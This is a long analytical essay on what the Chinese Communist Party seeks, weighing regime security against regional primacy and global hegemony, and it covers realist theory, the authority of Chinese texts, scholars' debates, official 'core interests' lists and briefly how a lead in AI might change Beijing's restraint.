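# Regime Security or Global Hegemony: What the Chinese Communist Party Seeks, and How It Would Use a Lead in AI

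## What is the dispute about, and what evidence could settle it?

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949. It controls the state and the army and has about 100 million members. Between 2000 and 2023 China's annual output grew from $1.2 trillion to $17 trillion, and the country now spends almost $300 billion a year on defense. Those figures come from *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), whose introduction the newsletter Pekingnology reprinted. People who study the subject disagree about the answer to the question in its title.

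Kang and colleagues argue that China is content with the world roughly as it is and worries mainly about the stability of its own regime. Five years earlier, an essay in *Foreign Policy* (2020) argued the opposite, that China was plainly preparing to contest American leadership of the whole world. It cited China's shipbuilding as one sign, since the Chinese navy launched more vessels between 2014 and 2018 than the German, Indian, Spanish and British navies had combined. Nobody disputes that China built these ships, but there is disagreement about what they are for.

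### A ladder of aims

The four main aims that analysts attribute to the Party differ in how much of the world they cover. The narrowest is regime security, which means keeping the Party in power and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. Chinese texts call this "political security", and no serious analyst doubts that the Party wants it.

The next most ambitious goal is regional primacy, in which China would be the strongest power in East Asia and able to keep rivals from acting there against its wishes. Primacy need not involve conquest. In his 2014 book chapter *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer expects a stronger China to set the limits of acceptable behavior for its neighbors, much as Washington did in 1962 when it refused to tolerate Soviet nuclear weapons in Cuba. The Quincy Institute's *Stop Worrying About Chinese Hegemony in Asia*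 describes how, under Chinese primacy, these neighbors would drift away from the United States and defer to Beijing on the foreign-policy questions it cares about.

The third rung, global preeminence, is a more recent proposal. Friedman (2026) argues in *How Far Do Beijing's Ambitions Reach?* that Beijing wants to be "first among equals" everywhere, with priority influence over rules and alliances, but without the burden of running the international order. Global hegemony, the top rung, means that one state sets and enforces the main rules for the world. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley come close to attributing this aim to the Party when they write that it "wants to be *the* superpower" (quoted in Kang and colleagues).

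Part of the dispute over Beijing's more ambitious aims is about terms. Graham Fletcher, a fellow of Australia's Lowy Institute, thinks Beijing intends to displace the United States as leader, but not quite to replace it, and is reluctant to take responsibility for the global commons. He calls the result a disorderly kind of hegemony. Friedman would call something very similar preeminence. The practical difference is whether Beijing would force its rules on governments that refused them.

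A Party that seeks preeminence would still want to stay in office, so the ample evidence that it cares about regime security does not count against the higher aims. It is harder to tell how the aims are connected, because leaders can want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Chinese leaders might want primacy in Asia because they regard it as their country's proper rank, or because nobody could threaten the Party from an Asia without American forces. The two motives look alike as long as the pursuit goes well. They can be told apart when it becomes dangerous, since leaders who want primacy only for safety then have a reason to stop.

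But the pursuit of safety has no obvious stopping point. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how the Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the governments of small Italian states, because a false step in their internal politics might disturb Austria's peace. The British politician Arthur Balfour complained that whenever he discussed the defense of India, the "gateways" that Britain had to guard had moved further from India. Both governments could extend their reach without adopting a new ambition. So a finding that the Party "only" wants regime security would not by itself tell us how far it will seek to extend its control.

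### Status quo, revision and the security dilemma

Scholars often ask whether China is a status-quo power, which accepts the existing distribution of territory, rules and influence, or a revisionist power, which seeks to change it. In *Is China a Status Quo Power?*, Johnston (2003) answered the skeptics of that period with a set of indicators on which some of China's behavior leaned toward the status quo.

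The labels are hard to apply, because a government can accept the international rules while resenting its rank. They are also hard to apply to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Kang and colleagues treat the claim as part of the status quo because, they argue, the rest of the region has agreed that Taiwan is Chinese. In Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2026), a set of four letters replying to them, the critics object that armed conflict in the Taiwan Strait would destroy the regional status quo. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns diplomatic title to the island and the second concerns who actually governs it.

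A state with no wish to change anything can still frighten its neighbors. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. Similarly, China's oil comes largely by sea from the Persian Gulf, through straits that Beijing does not control, and a fleet that could protect the tankers could also threaten Japan. An observer can therefore infer rather little about a state's aims from its military strength alone.

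Realists, who explain international politics by power and fear, agree that states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them to protect them. They disagree about how a state should respond. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Kenneth Waltz (1988) holds that states want security above all and that power is only a means to it. A state with too little power invites attack, and one with too much alarms other states, which then arm and combine against it. A sensible government therefore seeks an appropriate amount of power. This position is now called defensive realism.

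Mearsheimer argues in his theory of offensive realism that the safest state is the strongest one. He starts from five assumptions: states live in anarchy, all of them have some capacity to attack, none can be certain of another's intentions, each ranks survival first, and each is reasonably good at pursuing it. Because a state cannot know how much power will be enough in twenty years, it should take what it can get. He thinks no state can achieve global hegemony, because armies have difficulty crossing oceans and conquered nations resist. A state can realistically aim to dominate its own region and prevent others from dominating theirs. Mearsheimer therefore expects a rich China to try to push American forces out of Asia. He also expects it to make trouble for Washington in the Western Hemisphere to occupy American attention, so Chinese forces in Latin America would be consistent with a purely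 regional aim.

The best reply to him is historical. Walt (2025), in *Hedging on Hegemony*, argues that a Chinese bid for regional hegemony would probably fail and that Beijing would be unwise to attempt it. On The International Security Podcast (2025), Walt reviewed earlier bids by France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, Germany (twice), and imperial Japan. All of them provoked coalitions that defeated them, mostly with catastrophic results. The United States succeeded, but it rose slowly and was far from the other great powers, which were busy with one another.

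Walt himself has written that China would like regional hegemony, so the disagreement is not about what China wants. He argues that seeking hegemony would be a blunder. The governments on his list sought it anyway. Defensive realism is good advice, but predicting restraint also requires assuming that Chinese leaders will see the odds as Walt does.

### What Beijing means by "hegemony"

Chinese officials' standard answer is that China will never seek hegemony (*baquan*). The term's meaning in Party usage goes back at least to a speech that Deng Xiaoping, then vice premier, gave at the United Nations in April 1974. In *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People's Republic of China*, Deng (1974) said that China was not a superpower and promised that it would never seek to be one. He defined a superpower as an imperialist country that subjects others everywhere to aggression, interference,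 control, subversion or plunder, and strives for world hegemony. This definition depends entirely on a country's conduct, not on its size, wealth or rank.

Deng kept to this. In 1978 he told a group of visitors that the test would be whether a more developed China would "act like an overlord and give orders to the world". In 1984, in *We Must Safeguard World Peace and Ensure Domestic Development*, he promised that China would side with the Third World even when it became "prosperous and powerful", and would never seek hegemony or bully others. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Never Seek Hegemony* (2022), Xi Jinping, the current leader, repeated the pledge in 2017 and said it would hold whatever stage of development China reached.

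Western scholars mostly use "hegemony" to mean a preponderance of power, however its holder uses it. The Party's term, *baquan*, has a different sense. *Hegemony and the Chinese Grand Strategy* (2026), a student essay in Small Wars Journal, argues that the Party objects to a kind of power rather than an amount of it. The essay is weak evidence for this reading of *baquan* because it works from *badao*, an older word for rule by force, but Deng's own words support the reading.

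If that is right, the pledge is compatible with primacy. Chinese leaders could say that China was not practicing *baquan* even if it became the leading power in Asia and its neighbors consulted Beijing before buying weapons or admitting foreign troops, as long as the leaders regarded this deference as freely given. They would not count the use of force against Taiwan as *baquan* either, since the Party classes Taiwan as an internal affair.

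The pledge still has some content. In 1974 Deng also condemned foreign military bases, and he opposed spheres of influence in any part of the world where they violated principles such as non-interference and respect for sovereignty. Primacy by open intimidation would therefore break the pledge on its own terms. The relevant evidence is the conduct on Fletcher's list: sanctions on foreign politicians and academics, pressure on Japan's defense industry through rare-earth supplies, and the rejection of international arbitration in the South China Sea. The difficulty is deciding who should judge that evidence. Deng invited the peoples of the world to overthrow China if it became a tyrant, but he also said in 1978 that such a China would no longer be socialist. A Party certain that it is socialist will therefore find it hard to conclude that it has broken the pledge.

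### Why intentions are hard to read

Intentions are in leaders' minds, as Mearsheimer says, and leaders change. Jervis adds that a government cannot bind its successors, or even itself, to its current aims. A government that hopes to dominate others also gains by denying it, and while it is weak it has good reason to act as if it had no such ambition. Deng's maxim about hiding capacities and biding time would suit a government with or without that ambition.

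Political scientists look for costly signals, which are acts that a state with hidden ambitions would be reluctant to perform. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by taking an expensive step up front, such as mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will punish them for breaking.

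Bayes' rule describes how much a signal should change an observer's mind. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how likely the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true and divided by how likely it is if the second is true. For example, an observer might start at even odds between limited aims (regime security and existing claims) and hegemonic ones. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

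| What the observer sees | Chance of it if aims are limited | Chance of it if aims are hegemonic | Resulting probability of limited aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peaceful official statement | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| No such statement | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| A concession over a border | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| No concession | 40% | 70% | 36% |

The peaceful statement moves the observer's estimate only from 50% to 51%, because either type of government would almost certainly make it. The concession moves it to 67%, because a state that means to dominate its neighbors loses more by giving up land than one that does not. This is why China's border settlements matter so much in the debate. By the scholar Taylor Fravel's count, China has settled 17 of its 23 border disputes since 1949.

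Kang and colleagues drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, but if these all repeat one approved line, their number adds almost no evidence. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, makes the basic objection that such data show only what China says it wants.

Pekingnology replies that Beijing teaches its peaceful message to schoolchildren, which shapes what citizens expect and makes the message politically harder to contradict later. In Fearon's terms, this would be tying hands, and a government with hegemonic plans would be less likely to send such a message. This argument has some force, but less than it would in a country where citizens could vote the leaders out, and less still if the leaders decide what counts as *baquan*.

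Pekingnology also asks why analysts believe the hawkish half of Chinese rhetoric and discard the peaceful half. Part of the answer is that surprising statements carry more information. In the table's invented numbers, the observer shifts 17 points when the expected reassurance is missing but only one point when it is present. But a hawkish statement is surprising only if a government with limited aims would rarely make it, and frightened governments talk tough too. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a threatened state that can arm, find allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. In that setting, even diplomatic statements that carry no direct penalty if false can change what one side believes about the other's intentions.

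The arithmetic will not settle the dispute, because people can contest every number in it. Someone who thinks an aspiring hegemon would settle minor borders half the time, so that it could focus on larger matters, gets 55% from the same concession instead of 67%. Someone who initially puts the chance of limited aims at 20% ends at 33%. Restraint by a weak state is also weaker evidence than restraint by a strong one. Doshi and colleagues make this point against Kang, arguing that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities. The most useful evidence would therefore be a recent choice that required a sacrifice from Beijing and concerned something it was strong enough to take.

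Fletcher includes AI among the fields in which Beijing aims to lead. The defensive realist case for Chinese restraint depends on other states being able to combine against a bid for dominance. A lead in AI so large that no other state could resist would remove that ability. The Party's conduct would then depend much more on what its leaders want and whether they could feel safe while anyone else remained outside their control.

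## Who speaks for Beijing, and what do Chinese scholars advise?

Most of the evidence about what the Party's leaders want is written, and there is far too much of it to read. Chinese publishers brought out almost 476,000 book titles in 2015, along with 1,906 newspapers and about 10,000 magazines, according to official figures cited in Miller's *Valedictory*, a 2018 essay on reading Chinese media. Some writers want China to lead the world and others think the idea is foolish, so a quotation proves little about the leaders' aims unless the reader knows whose views it represents.

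### How a text gets its rank

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, formulated the usual rule that an official comment's authority depends on its issuer's rank in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) is a guide for journalists based on this rule. A text also gains authority from the officials who approve it before publication.

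The most authoritative documents are the general secretary's report to the Party congress every five years and the decisions that the Central Committee, a body of about 200 full members, adopts between congresses. Drafting groups spend months on these documents and circulate them for comment, so analysts treat the wording as the Party's agreed position. Speeches by the top leaders are equally authoritative. On foreign affairs, a statement in the name of the government outranks one from the Foreign Ministry, which outranks a remark by the ministry's spokesperson. An editorial in *People's Daily* also ranks high, because the newspaper belongs to the Central Committee.

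Some *People's Daily* commentaries appear under reserved pen names, which are puns. "Zhong Sheng", the byline on many attacks on American policy, sounds like "voice of China". "Zhong Zuwen" stands for "article of the Central Organization Department", the office that controls senior appointments. According to China Media Project's *Pen Names for Power Struggles* (2022), a writing team inside the relevant office usually drafts such a piece and sends it to senior officials for changes. Analysts are unsure how much weight to give these commentaries. Swaine (2021), in *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, calls them quasi-authoritative, although in an earlier paper he had downgraded Zhong Sheng to a prominent non-authoritative source.

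*Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, publishes articles that carry very different degrees of authority. A speech by Xi has his authority wherever it appears. When the journal published an analysis of American populism by Wang Dong, a professor at Peking University, it meant little more than that the editors found the article acceptable. In *Occidental Fall*, their 2026 update of Swaine's study, Czin and Matthias give more weight to an article on the decay of American hegemony that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in *Qiushi* in December 2025.

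Military textbooks such as *The Science of Military Strategy* rank lower. They are good evidence of how officers expect to fight but not of what the Politburo wants. Think-tank papers, scholars' essays and popular books rank lower still, as does the *Global Times*, a combative tabloid that *People's Daily* owns. Miller considers nothing in the *Global Times* authoritative, because it is a commercial publication and does not represent its parent paper. Even so, *The Guardian* once based a headline about China planning to take Taiwan by force on a *Global Times* editorial.

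The rank of the body issuing a Chinese warning shows how seriously the leaders take a matter, but not what they will do about it. In July 1978 provincial officials were protesting about incidents on the border with Vietnam. By the autumn the Foreign Ministry was issuing "strong protests" in its own name. On December 25 *People's Daily* told Hanoi, in an editorial headed "Our Forbearance Is Limited," not to complain later that it had received no clear warning. On February 17, 1979, the government itself announced a counterattack, and Chinese troops went in. A reader who tracked the rank of these warnings would have seen the war coming. But in 1999 Beijing's warnings over Taiwan reached the same top rank, and it did not attack.

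### What Xi said behind closed doors

Miller describes two channels. The Party uses public media to announce and explain a line it has already decided, while officials and experts use restricted "internal" publications to argue about what the line should be. The public channel can be highly uniform. From December 1964, state media always listed the "four modernizations" in the same order, with agriculture first. In February 1981 they all began listing industry first, and no official explained why.

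This uniformity makes the official line easy to identify. It also means that a leader's belief can be absent from the public record for years, as happened with American decline. In 2021 Swaine sorted Chinese statements on the subject by rank and found that the views expressed varied greatly from one rank to another.

| Rank | What writers were saying about American decline by 2021 |
|---|---|
| Authoritative: leaders, ministries, *People's Daily* editorials | The world was seeing "great changes unseen in a century", but American power would stay ahead for a long time |
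| Quasi-authoritative: pen-name commentaries, some articles by officials | The United States suffered from "hegemonic anxiety" and was harming itself by resisting a world of several powers |
| Non-authoritative: scholars, tabloids, popular authors | Everything from "inevitable" decline to no real decline at all |

One retired general said Washington had "hegemonic menopause syndrome". Swaine found no direct quotation of Xi using the popular slogan that the East is rising and the West declining. He concluded that there was not yet proof that Beijing was basing its policy on a belief that American decline was irreversible, and he criticized the American scholar Rush Doshi for citing a Chinese professor, Jin Canrong, as evidence of what the leadership believed.

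Xi did use the slogan in February 2023, at a study session for new members of the Central Committee. According to Czin and Matthias, he told the members that Western countries were "increasingly mired in difficulties" and contrasted order in China with chaos in the West. *Qiushi* published the speech almost two years later. Swaine had written that Xi might have used the phrase in internal meetings. The ranking method had correctly identified what the leadership was prepared to say in public in 2021, but it could not show what leaders said internally.

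Internal speeches are valuable because the speaker is not trying to reassure foreigners, but they have their own distortions. Czin and Matthias think Xi was partly trying to motivate a new leadership team and advertise his own record. Party editors then decide what outsiders may read. The printed version, Xi's *Comprehensively Advancing the Building of a Strong Country* (2024), runs to more than 11,000 characters but is only the "main part" of the speech. Leaks avoid this editing, but they are rare. Rudd's *The World According to Xi Jinping* draws on one, a 2013 speech on ideology that state media did not report and that became public three months later. Even a complete transcript would leave doubt about whether the speaker was sincere. Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* leaves open whether Xi privately believes in permanent American decline or uses the idea to bolster the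 Party at home.

The belief, if he holds it, did not have the effect that some analysts expected. Czin and Matthias find that China's policy toward Washington stayed largely reactive until 2025. Foreign Ministry officials said in 2024 that China would "not gamble on the United States losing". A government that thinks time is on its side has little reason to provoke a dangerous rival.

The volume of commentary is also a poor guide to what Chinese leaders think. Hass found in the 2026 essay *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus* that references to American decline in official outlets had dropped steeply, perhaps because Beijing did not want to provoke Donald Trump. Chinese leaders are unlikely to have suddenly changed their minds about America. This is a problem for any study that counts articles, including the one by Kang and colleagues.

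### The hundred-year marathon

In *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), Michael Pillsbury, who advised the Pentagon on China for decades, argues that hawks in and around the Chinese military have drawn the Party into a secret plan to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049, a century after the Party took power. He says Americans have missed the plan because their Chinese contacts deceive them and few American experts read Chinese well.

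The Washington Examiner's *Numero Uno* praised the declassified material and defector interviews in Pillsbury's book, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Secret Plan to Supplant the United States* found his conversations with Chinese contacts fascinating. Specialists were harsher. According to *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception* (Mattis 2015), Pillsbury's main evidence is the work of military researchers who look to the Warring States period, more than two thousand years ago, for ways to topple a dominant power. These sources are low-ranking and cannot show that the Politburo adopted the plan.

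The title of Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon* rests on the work of Liu Mingfu, a colonel who had taught at China's National Defense University. Liu's 2010 book, *The China Dream*, urged China to overtake the United States as the top military power, and Pillsbury writes that he first saw a written reference to the "Hundred-Year Marathon" there. Blanchette's *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World* traces Pillsbury's footnote to a 2013 *Wall Street Journal* article, which mentions Liu's prediction of a "marathon contest" once. Miller names Liu's book among several whose political significance is uncertain, since publishers may bring out such titles because they sell. The book is also weak evidence that Beijing was already seeking military supremacy, because people do not usually campaign for a policy that they know their government already has.

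Blanchette also objects to the translations. Pillsbury renders *da tong*, an old Confucian phrase for a harmonious world at peace, as "an era of unipolar dominance". He also quotes *People's Daily* in 2011 as boasting that China was no longer left to the West's "tender mercies", but he took the words from an American website's summary, and Blanchette found the original noticeably milder. Mattis disputes Pillsbury's account of how Washington and Beijing reconciled around 1970, in which China lured a reluctant Richard Nixon. Nixon had publicly called for a new relationship in 1967, two years before the Chinese signals Pillsbury relies on, and the record of his first weeks in office shows that he asked officials to explore one.

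Pillsbury has a reasonable reply to the complaint about rank. Nobody would announce a secret plan in a Party congress report, so an analyst who trusted only authoritative texts would miss it. Xi's 2023 speech shows that leaders say things in closed meetings that they avoid in public. But Pillsbury treats the moderates who meet Americans as part of the deception and the hawks as candid, and by that standard almost any country with outspoken, hawkish colonels would seem to have a secret plan. An internal Party document setting out the marathon would strengthen his case, but he does not produce one.

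None of this shows that the thesis is false, and Mattis calls the broader concerns behind it sensible. Pillsbury is not the only analyst to rely on unofficial writers. In 2021 Blanchette himself co-wrote a study warning that talk of American decline was making Beijing overconfident, and Swaine criticized the study for relying solely on non-authoritative sources.

### What the scholars recommend

Chinese scholars are more useful as a guide to what educated people close to the government think China should do. They disagree a good deal, and some of the most ambitious are not hawks.

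Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University wants China to lead and thinks it must earn the position. In *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power* (2011), he borrows a distinction between humane authority, hegemony and tyranny from the third-century BCE philosopher Xunzi. A tyrant relies on force and tricks. A hegemon is strong and keeps its word to its allies. A state with humane authority governs so well at home and behaves so well abroad that others choose to follow it. In *The New York Times* that year, Yan argued that China could defeat the United States by winning more friends, which would require it to protect its partners as well as trade with them. He has long urged Beijing to abandon its official policy of not forming alliances.

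Wang Jisi, a specialist on the United States at Peking University, has mostly argued that China should avoid a collision with Washington. In 2012, as the Obama administration shifted attention to East Asia, he proposed that China "march west" by building up ties with Central Asia, South Asia and the Middle East, where it was less likely to meet American forces and might even cooperate with the United States. Shi Yinhong of Renmin University has warned for about a decade of "strategic overdraft", meaning that China is stretching its strength across too many fronts at once. He had in mind the artificial islands in the South China Sea, the lending program known as the Belt and Road, and quarrels with several neighbors. Both men, like Walt, give prudential advice. It is based on the current limits of China's power, so a much stronger China could accept it and still expand.

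Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, bases his proposal for world order on *tianxia*, literally "all under heaven". The Zhou dynasty used the term some three thousand years ago for a single political world made up of many smaller communities. In *The Tianxia System* (2005), Zhao argues that a world of sovereign states cannot solve the world's problems, because each state looks after itself and treats the rest as outsiders. He proposes an institution that would include the whole world and belong to everyone. The proposal does not formally call for Chinese rule, but the political scientist William Callahan objected in 2008 that it amounts to a new hegemony that updates imperial China's hierarchy. The objection is hard to dismiss, because Zhao says much more about the system's principles than about who would run it or how a people could leave a system meant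 to include everyone.

Jiang Shigong, a legal theorist long based at Peking University, is blunter about power. In a 2019 essay on empire and world order, he argues that empires have always been the main actors in history and that nation-states are a thin layer on top. In his account, regional empires gave way to one world empire, which Britain built and the United States inherited. Jiang thinks this empire is now failing because liberalism has produced inequality, weak government and cultural emptiness. He argues that whichever civilization solves these problems will supply the design for the next world empire, and he wants China to prepare by learning how the West built the present one. Among well-known Chinese academics, he comes closest to the top rung of the ladder of aims, though he does not declare that China will reach it.

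### Should China fill the space that Washington is leaving?

Trump's retreat from American commitments has made it a practical question whether China would take over the American role. Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua's Centre for International Security and Strategy, told a public seminar in Beijing in June 2026 that China has neither the will nor the capacity to do so. Yang reported in *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?* (2026) that Da thinks American institutional leadership is ending but American national power is not. Da added that the United States became the largest economy in the late nineteenth century but took more than fifty years to take on global leadership. That comparison can support either side, since the United States did eventually lead.

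Yan Xuetong and his colleague Sun Xuefeng reached a similar answer in April 2026, in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. They write that the large gap in material capabilities is why Beijing does not intend to replace Washington "in the foreseeable future". They also say Beijing has a strong ambition to lead global governance and wants a security order without alliances, and they do not repeat Yan's earlier advice that China form alliances.

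The difference between Da's reasons and those of Yan and Sun matters because restraint that rests only on a lack of capacity should weaken as the gap closes, and decisive AI would close it very quickly. If China also lacks the will to dominate, its restraint might continue after the gap closes. Da argues that it lacks the will because it is not a universalist power, meaning that it has no creed it wants everyone to adopt. That is a more durable reason than weakness, but it rules out only one motive for dominating others, and governments have often done so to feel safe.

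Other scholars would wait. Feng (2026), in a radio report from March, interviewed academics, including Wang Dong, who thought China could sit back while the United States damaged itself through polarization and tariff disputes with its allies. Policy Magazine's *'Empire's Tolling Bell'* quotes a more triumphalist group of Chinese scholars, who expect the fight over Trump's succession to push America toward "Third Worldization". Wang Wen of Renmin University, whom Hass quotes, is more guarded and recommends "avoiding conflict, engaging in limited cooperation, and preparing for long-term competition". An older minority view is that American decline would be bad for China. Swaine cites a former vice dean of China Foreign Affairs University who held this view, reasoning that China needs stability.

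Beijing's spending so far is consistent with the cautious advice. Hass finds that Chinese foreign aid has stayed roughly flat while American aid has shrunk, and that lending by China's state policy banks for Belt and Road projects has fallen sharply. He takes this as a sign that China may be unwilling to pay for leadership. He also thinks Beijing is content to accumulate power patiently until other countries recognize it as the leader of a new political order. China would have spent about the same in 2026 whether it did not want that position or was waiting to get it cheaply, so the spending figures can't show which is true.

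### How freely can they disagree?

The debate is real, but it has limits. Miller describes how Chinese editors play "edge ball", a table-tennis term for a shot that just clips the edge of the table, by printing what will attract readers while trying to avoid the censors' attention. Jessica Chen Weiss, an American political scientist, told The China Project that unofficial articles reveal the bounds of acceptable debate, and that when an article disappears, observers learn that its author went too far. In March 2022 Hu Wei, a Shanghai scholar attached to a government advisory body, argued in an essay that Beijing should cut its ties with Vladimir Putin as soon as possible, and censors blocked the website that had carried it. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, attacked Xi's removal of presidential term limits in 2018 and had lost his job by 2020.

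The audience affects the wording too. MEMRI's *Renowned Chinese Academic Yan Xuetong* (2021) compared the Chinese and English versions of an essay by Yan. In the Chinese version, China would be "opposing Western values". In the English version, published in *Foreign Affairs*, it would only push back against the notion that those values have universal appeal. The translators may be responsible for some of the difference, but a foreign reader who saw only the English would have thought Yan's position milder than it appears in Chinese.

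The range of opinion among Chinese scholars shows which subjects the Party has closed to debate. No prominent scholar in China publicly argues that Taiwan should be free to choose independence. Scholars do argue over whether China should seek allies, cut its commitments or think about running a world empire, which suggests that the leadership has not imposed an answer. This is evidence against a settled plan for global hegemony, but only modest evidence, because a leadership with such a plan would lose little by letting professors debate it and would gain something whenever one of them reassured foreigners.

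Scholars can also report what they hear. In 2012 Wang Jisi and the American Kenneth Lieberthal wrote a joint study of distrust between their governments, in which Wang wrote that China's leaders saw the United States as a declining power in the long run. In 2016 Foreign Minister Wang Yi still publicly denied that America was in decline. A foreign minister's statements usually carry more authority than a scholar's, but Xi's 2023 speech supports Wang Jisi's account.

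## How does the Party rank its own interests?

Chinese scholars can publicly debate alliances and empire, but not the Party's right to rule or its claim to Taiwan. The government calls such matters "core interests" (*hexin liyi*) and says it will never trade them away. Its list of these interests is the closest thing to an official ranking of what the Party wants. People who think China's aims are limited often cite the list, because it is short and most of it concerns China itself.

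### From one island to a general list

Chinese media first used the phrase "core interests" about other countries. In June 1980 *People's Daily* wrote that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan threatened the core interests of the West. Swaine's *China's Assertive Behavior* (2011) traces the phrase's earliest use for China's own foreign relations to a February 2002 article in which Wang Jisi urged Beijing and Washington to keep their differences from damaging either side's core interests. Officials took up the phrase on January 19, 2003, when Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan applied it to Taiwan in a meeting with US Secretary of State Colin Powell.

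Swaine thinks officials probably adopted the phrase "core interests" because of Taiwan. Beijing feared that the island's president, Chen Shui-bian, was moving toward formal independence, possibly with American backing. In 2006 officials extended the phrase to Tibet and Xinjiang, two western regions where Beijing fears separatism. By the end of the decade the phrase was routine. *People's Daily* mentioned China's core interests in foreign policy in 260 articles in 2009 and 325 in 2010.

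Dai Bingguo, then the senior official for foreign policy, gave the first general definition of China's "core interests" at a meeting with American officials in July 2009. He listed China's "basic systems" and national security first. His *Adhere to the Path of Peaceful Development* (Dai, 2010) explained that this meant the leadership of the Party and the socialist system, though he called the list his "personal understanding". *China's Peaceful Development* (2011), a white paper from the State Council Information Office stating official government policy, gave a longer list.

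| Text | Items, in order |
|---|---|
| Dai's remarks, 2009 | Political system and national security; sovereignty and territorial integrity; economic and social development |
| White paper, 2011 | Sovereignty; national security; territorial integrity; reunification; political system and social stability; safeguards for development |
| White paper, 2025 | State power; sovereignty; unity and territorial integrity; the people's wellbeing; sustainable development |

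The 2011 list put the political system fifth, but that probably doesn't mean the Party ranked sovereignty above its own rule. Unlike Dai, the 2011 drafters did not number their items. They were also writing to reassure foreigners, who are more likely to sympathize with a defense of sovereignty than with a defense of one-party rule.

*China's "Core Interests" and the East China Sea* (Campbell, Meick and colleagues, 2013) describes how Chinese officials also use the list in diplomacy, pressing other governments to acknowledge it and then holding them to it. In November 2009, Barack Obama agreed to a joint statement that called respect for each other's core interests "extremely important". Beijing cited the statement when objecting to American arms sales to Taiwan. American negotiators kept the phrase "core interests" out of the next joint statement, in January 2011.

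### Political security comes first

Xi made the Party's ranking clear on April 15, 2014, when he set out a concept called "comprehensive national security" at the first full meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that he chairs. The concept covered eleven fields, from the military to the environment, and made political security the foundation of the rest. China's legislature made the concept binding in the National Security Law, passed on July 1, 2015. Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which state power, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustainable development and "other major interests" face relatively little danger.

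China's official definition of its core interests now nearly matches its definition of national security. *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, 2025), the official bilingual edition of a white paper, lists the same items in the same order, without the "other major interests". Both lists begin with state power (*guojia zhengquan*), which refers to the power to govern. The white paper also calls political security the "lifeline" of national security and defines it fundamentally as keeping the Party in office.

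Officials are supposed to plan every other kind of security with political security in mind, and to stop other risks from turning into political ones. A banking crisis or an epidemic is dangerous partly because it might weaken the Party. The white paper justifies this priority by arguing that without political security, China would fragment and national rejuvenation would become impossible. It also describes the Party, the people and the country as inseparable. An official who accepts that will find it hard to recognize when the Party's interest differs from the nation's.

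### Has the list grown?

In April 2010 *The New York Times* reported that Chinese officials had told two American visitors that the South China Sea was a core interest. Other media repeated the story, and many observers took it as proof that China's claims were expanding. Swaine searched official Chinese sources and found no public statement calling the sea a core interest. Well-informed American officials told him that the Chinese side had raised it as an important issue but had not called it a core interest. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, later said that Dai had told her in May 2010 that it was one. Swaine could not rule out that a Chinese official had said so privately, but another American official denied that Dai had.

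A similar confusion arose over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. On April 26, 2013, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the islands were "of course" a core interest. The ministry's transcript softened this to a statement that the issue "touches on" core interests. Campbell and colleagues concluded that Chinese policy had probably not changed.

Beijing has reasons to leave the matter unclear. Swaine argues that calling the South China Sea a core interest would alarm the other claimants, while denying that it is one would look weak at home. The 2025 white paper still doesn't call either place a core interest, but it asserts "indisputable sovereignty" over the Nansha (Spratly) Islands and lists territorial integrity as a core interest. A Chinese official could combine the two statements to argue that the islands are a core interest whenever that suited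 Beijing.

The places on China's list are much the same as in 2006, though Hong Kong is now more prominent. This is good evidence against the view that China adds territory to its list as it grows stronger. But the meaning of security has broadened a great deal. Xi's eleven fields of security had become twenty by 2025, including data, artificial intelligence, the deep sea, the polar regions and "overseas interests".

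The Chinese text of the 2025 white paper commits the government to "maintain and shape" (*weihu he suzao*) national security. The English version has "maintaining and strengthening", which loses the suggestion that China should actively change its surroundings. In the Chinese text, the government also admits that foreigners still control some key technologies on which China depends, but the English version omits this. Both versions call for China to consolidate its strategic support in neighboring regions. These passages contain no territorial claims, but a government could pursue security defined this way almost anywhere.

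### Rejuvenation by 2049

The Party wants to keep its core interests and to achieve national rejuvenation by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Rejuvenation means restoring China to wealth, strength and standing, and it includes unification with Taiwan.

The 2049 date and the basic goal both predate Xi. In the 2011 white paper, the target for the centenary was a modern country with the income per head of a "medium-developed" one. Xi made rejuvenation his central theme in November 2012, calling it the "Chinese dream". At the 2017 Party congress he promised that by mid-century China would be "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence". In 2020 the Party brought the income target forward to 2035. The goal for 2049 had become more ambitious and, unlike the earlier one, concerned China's rank in the world.

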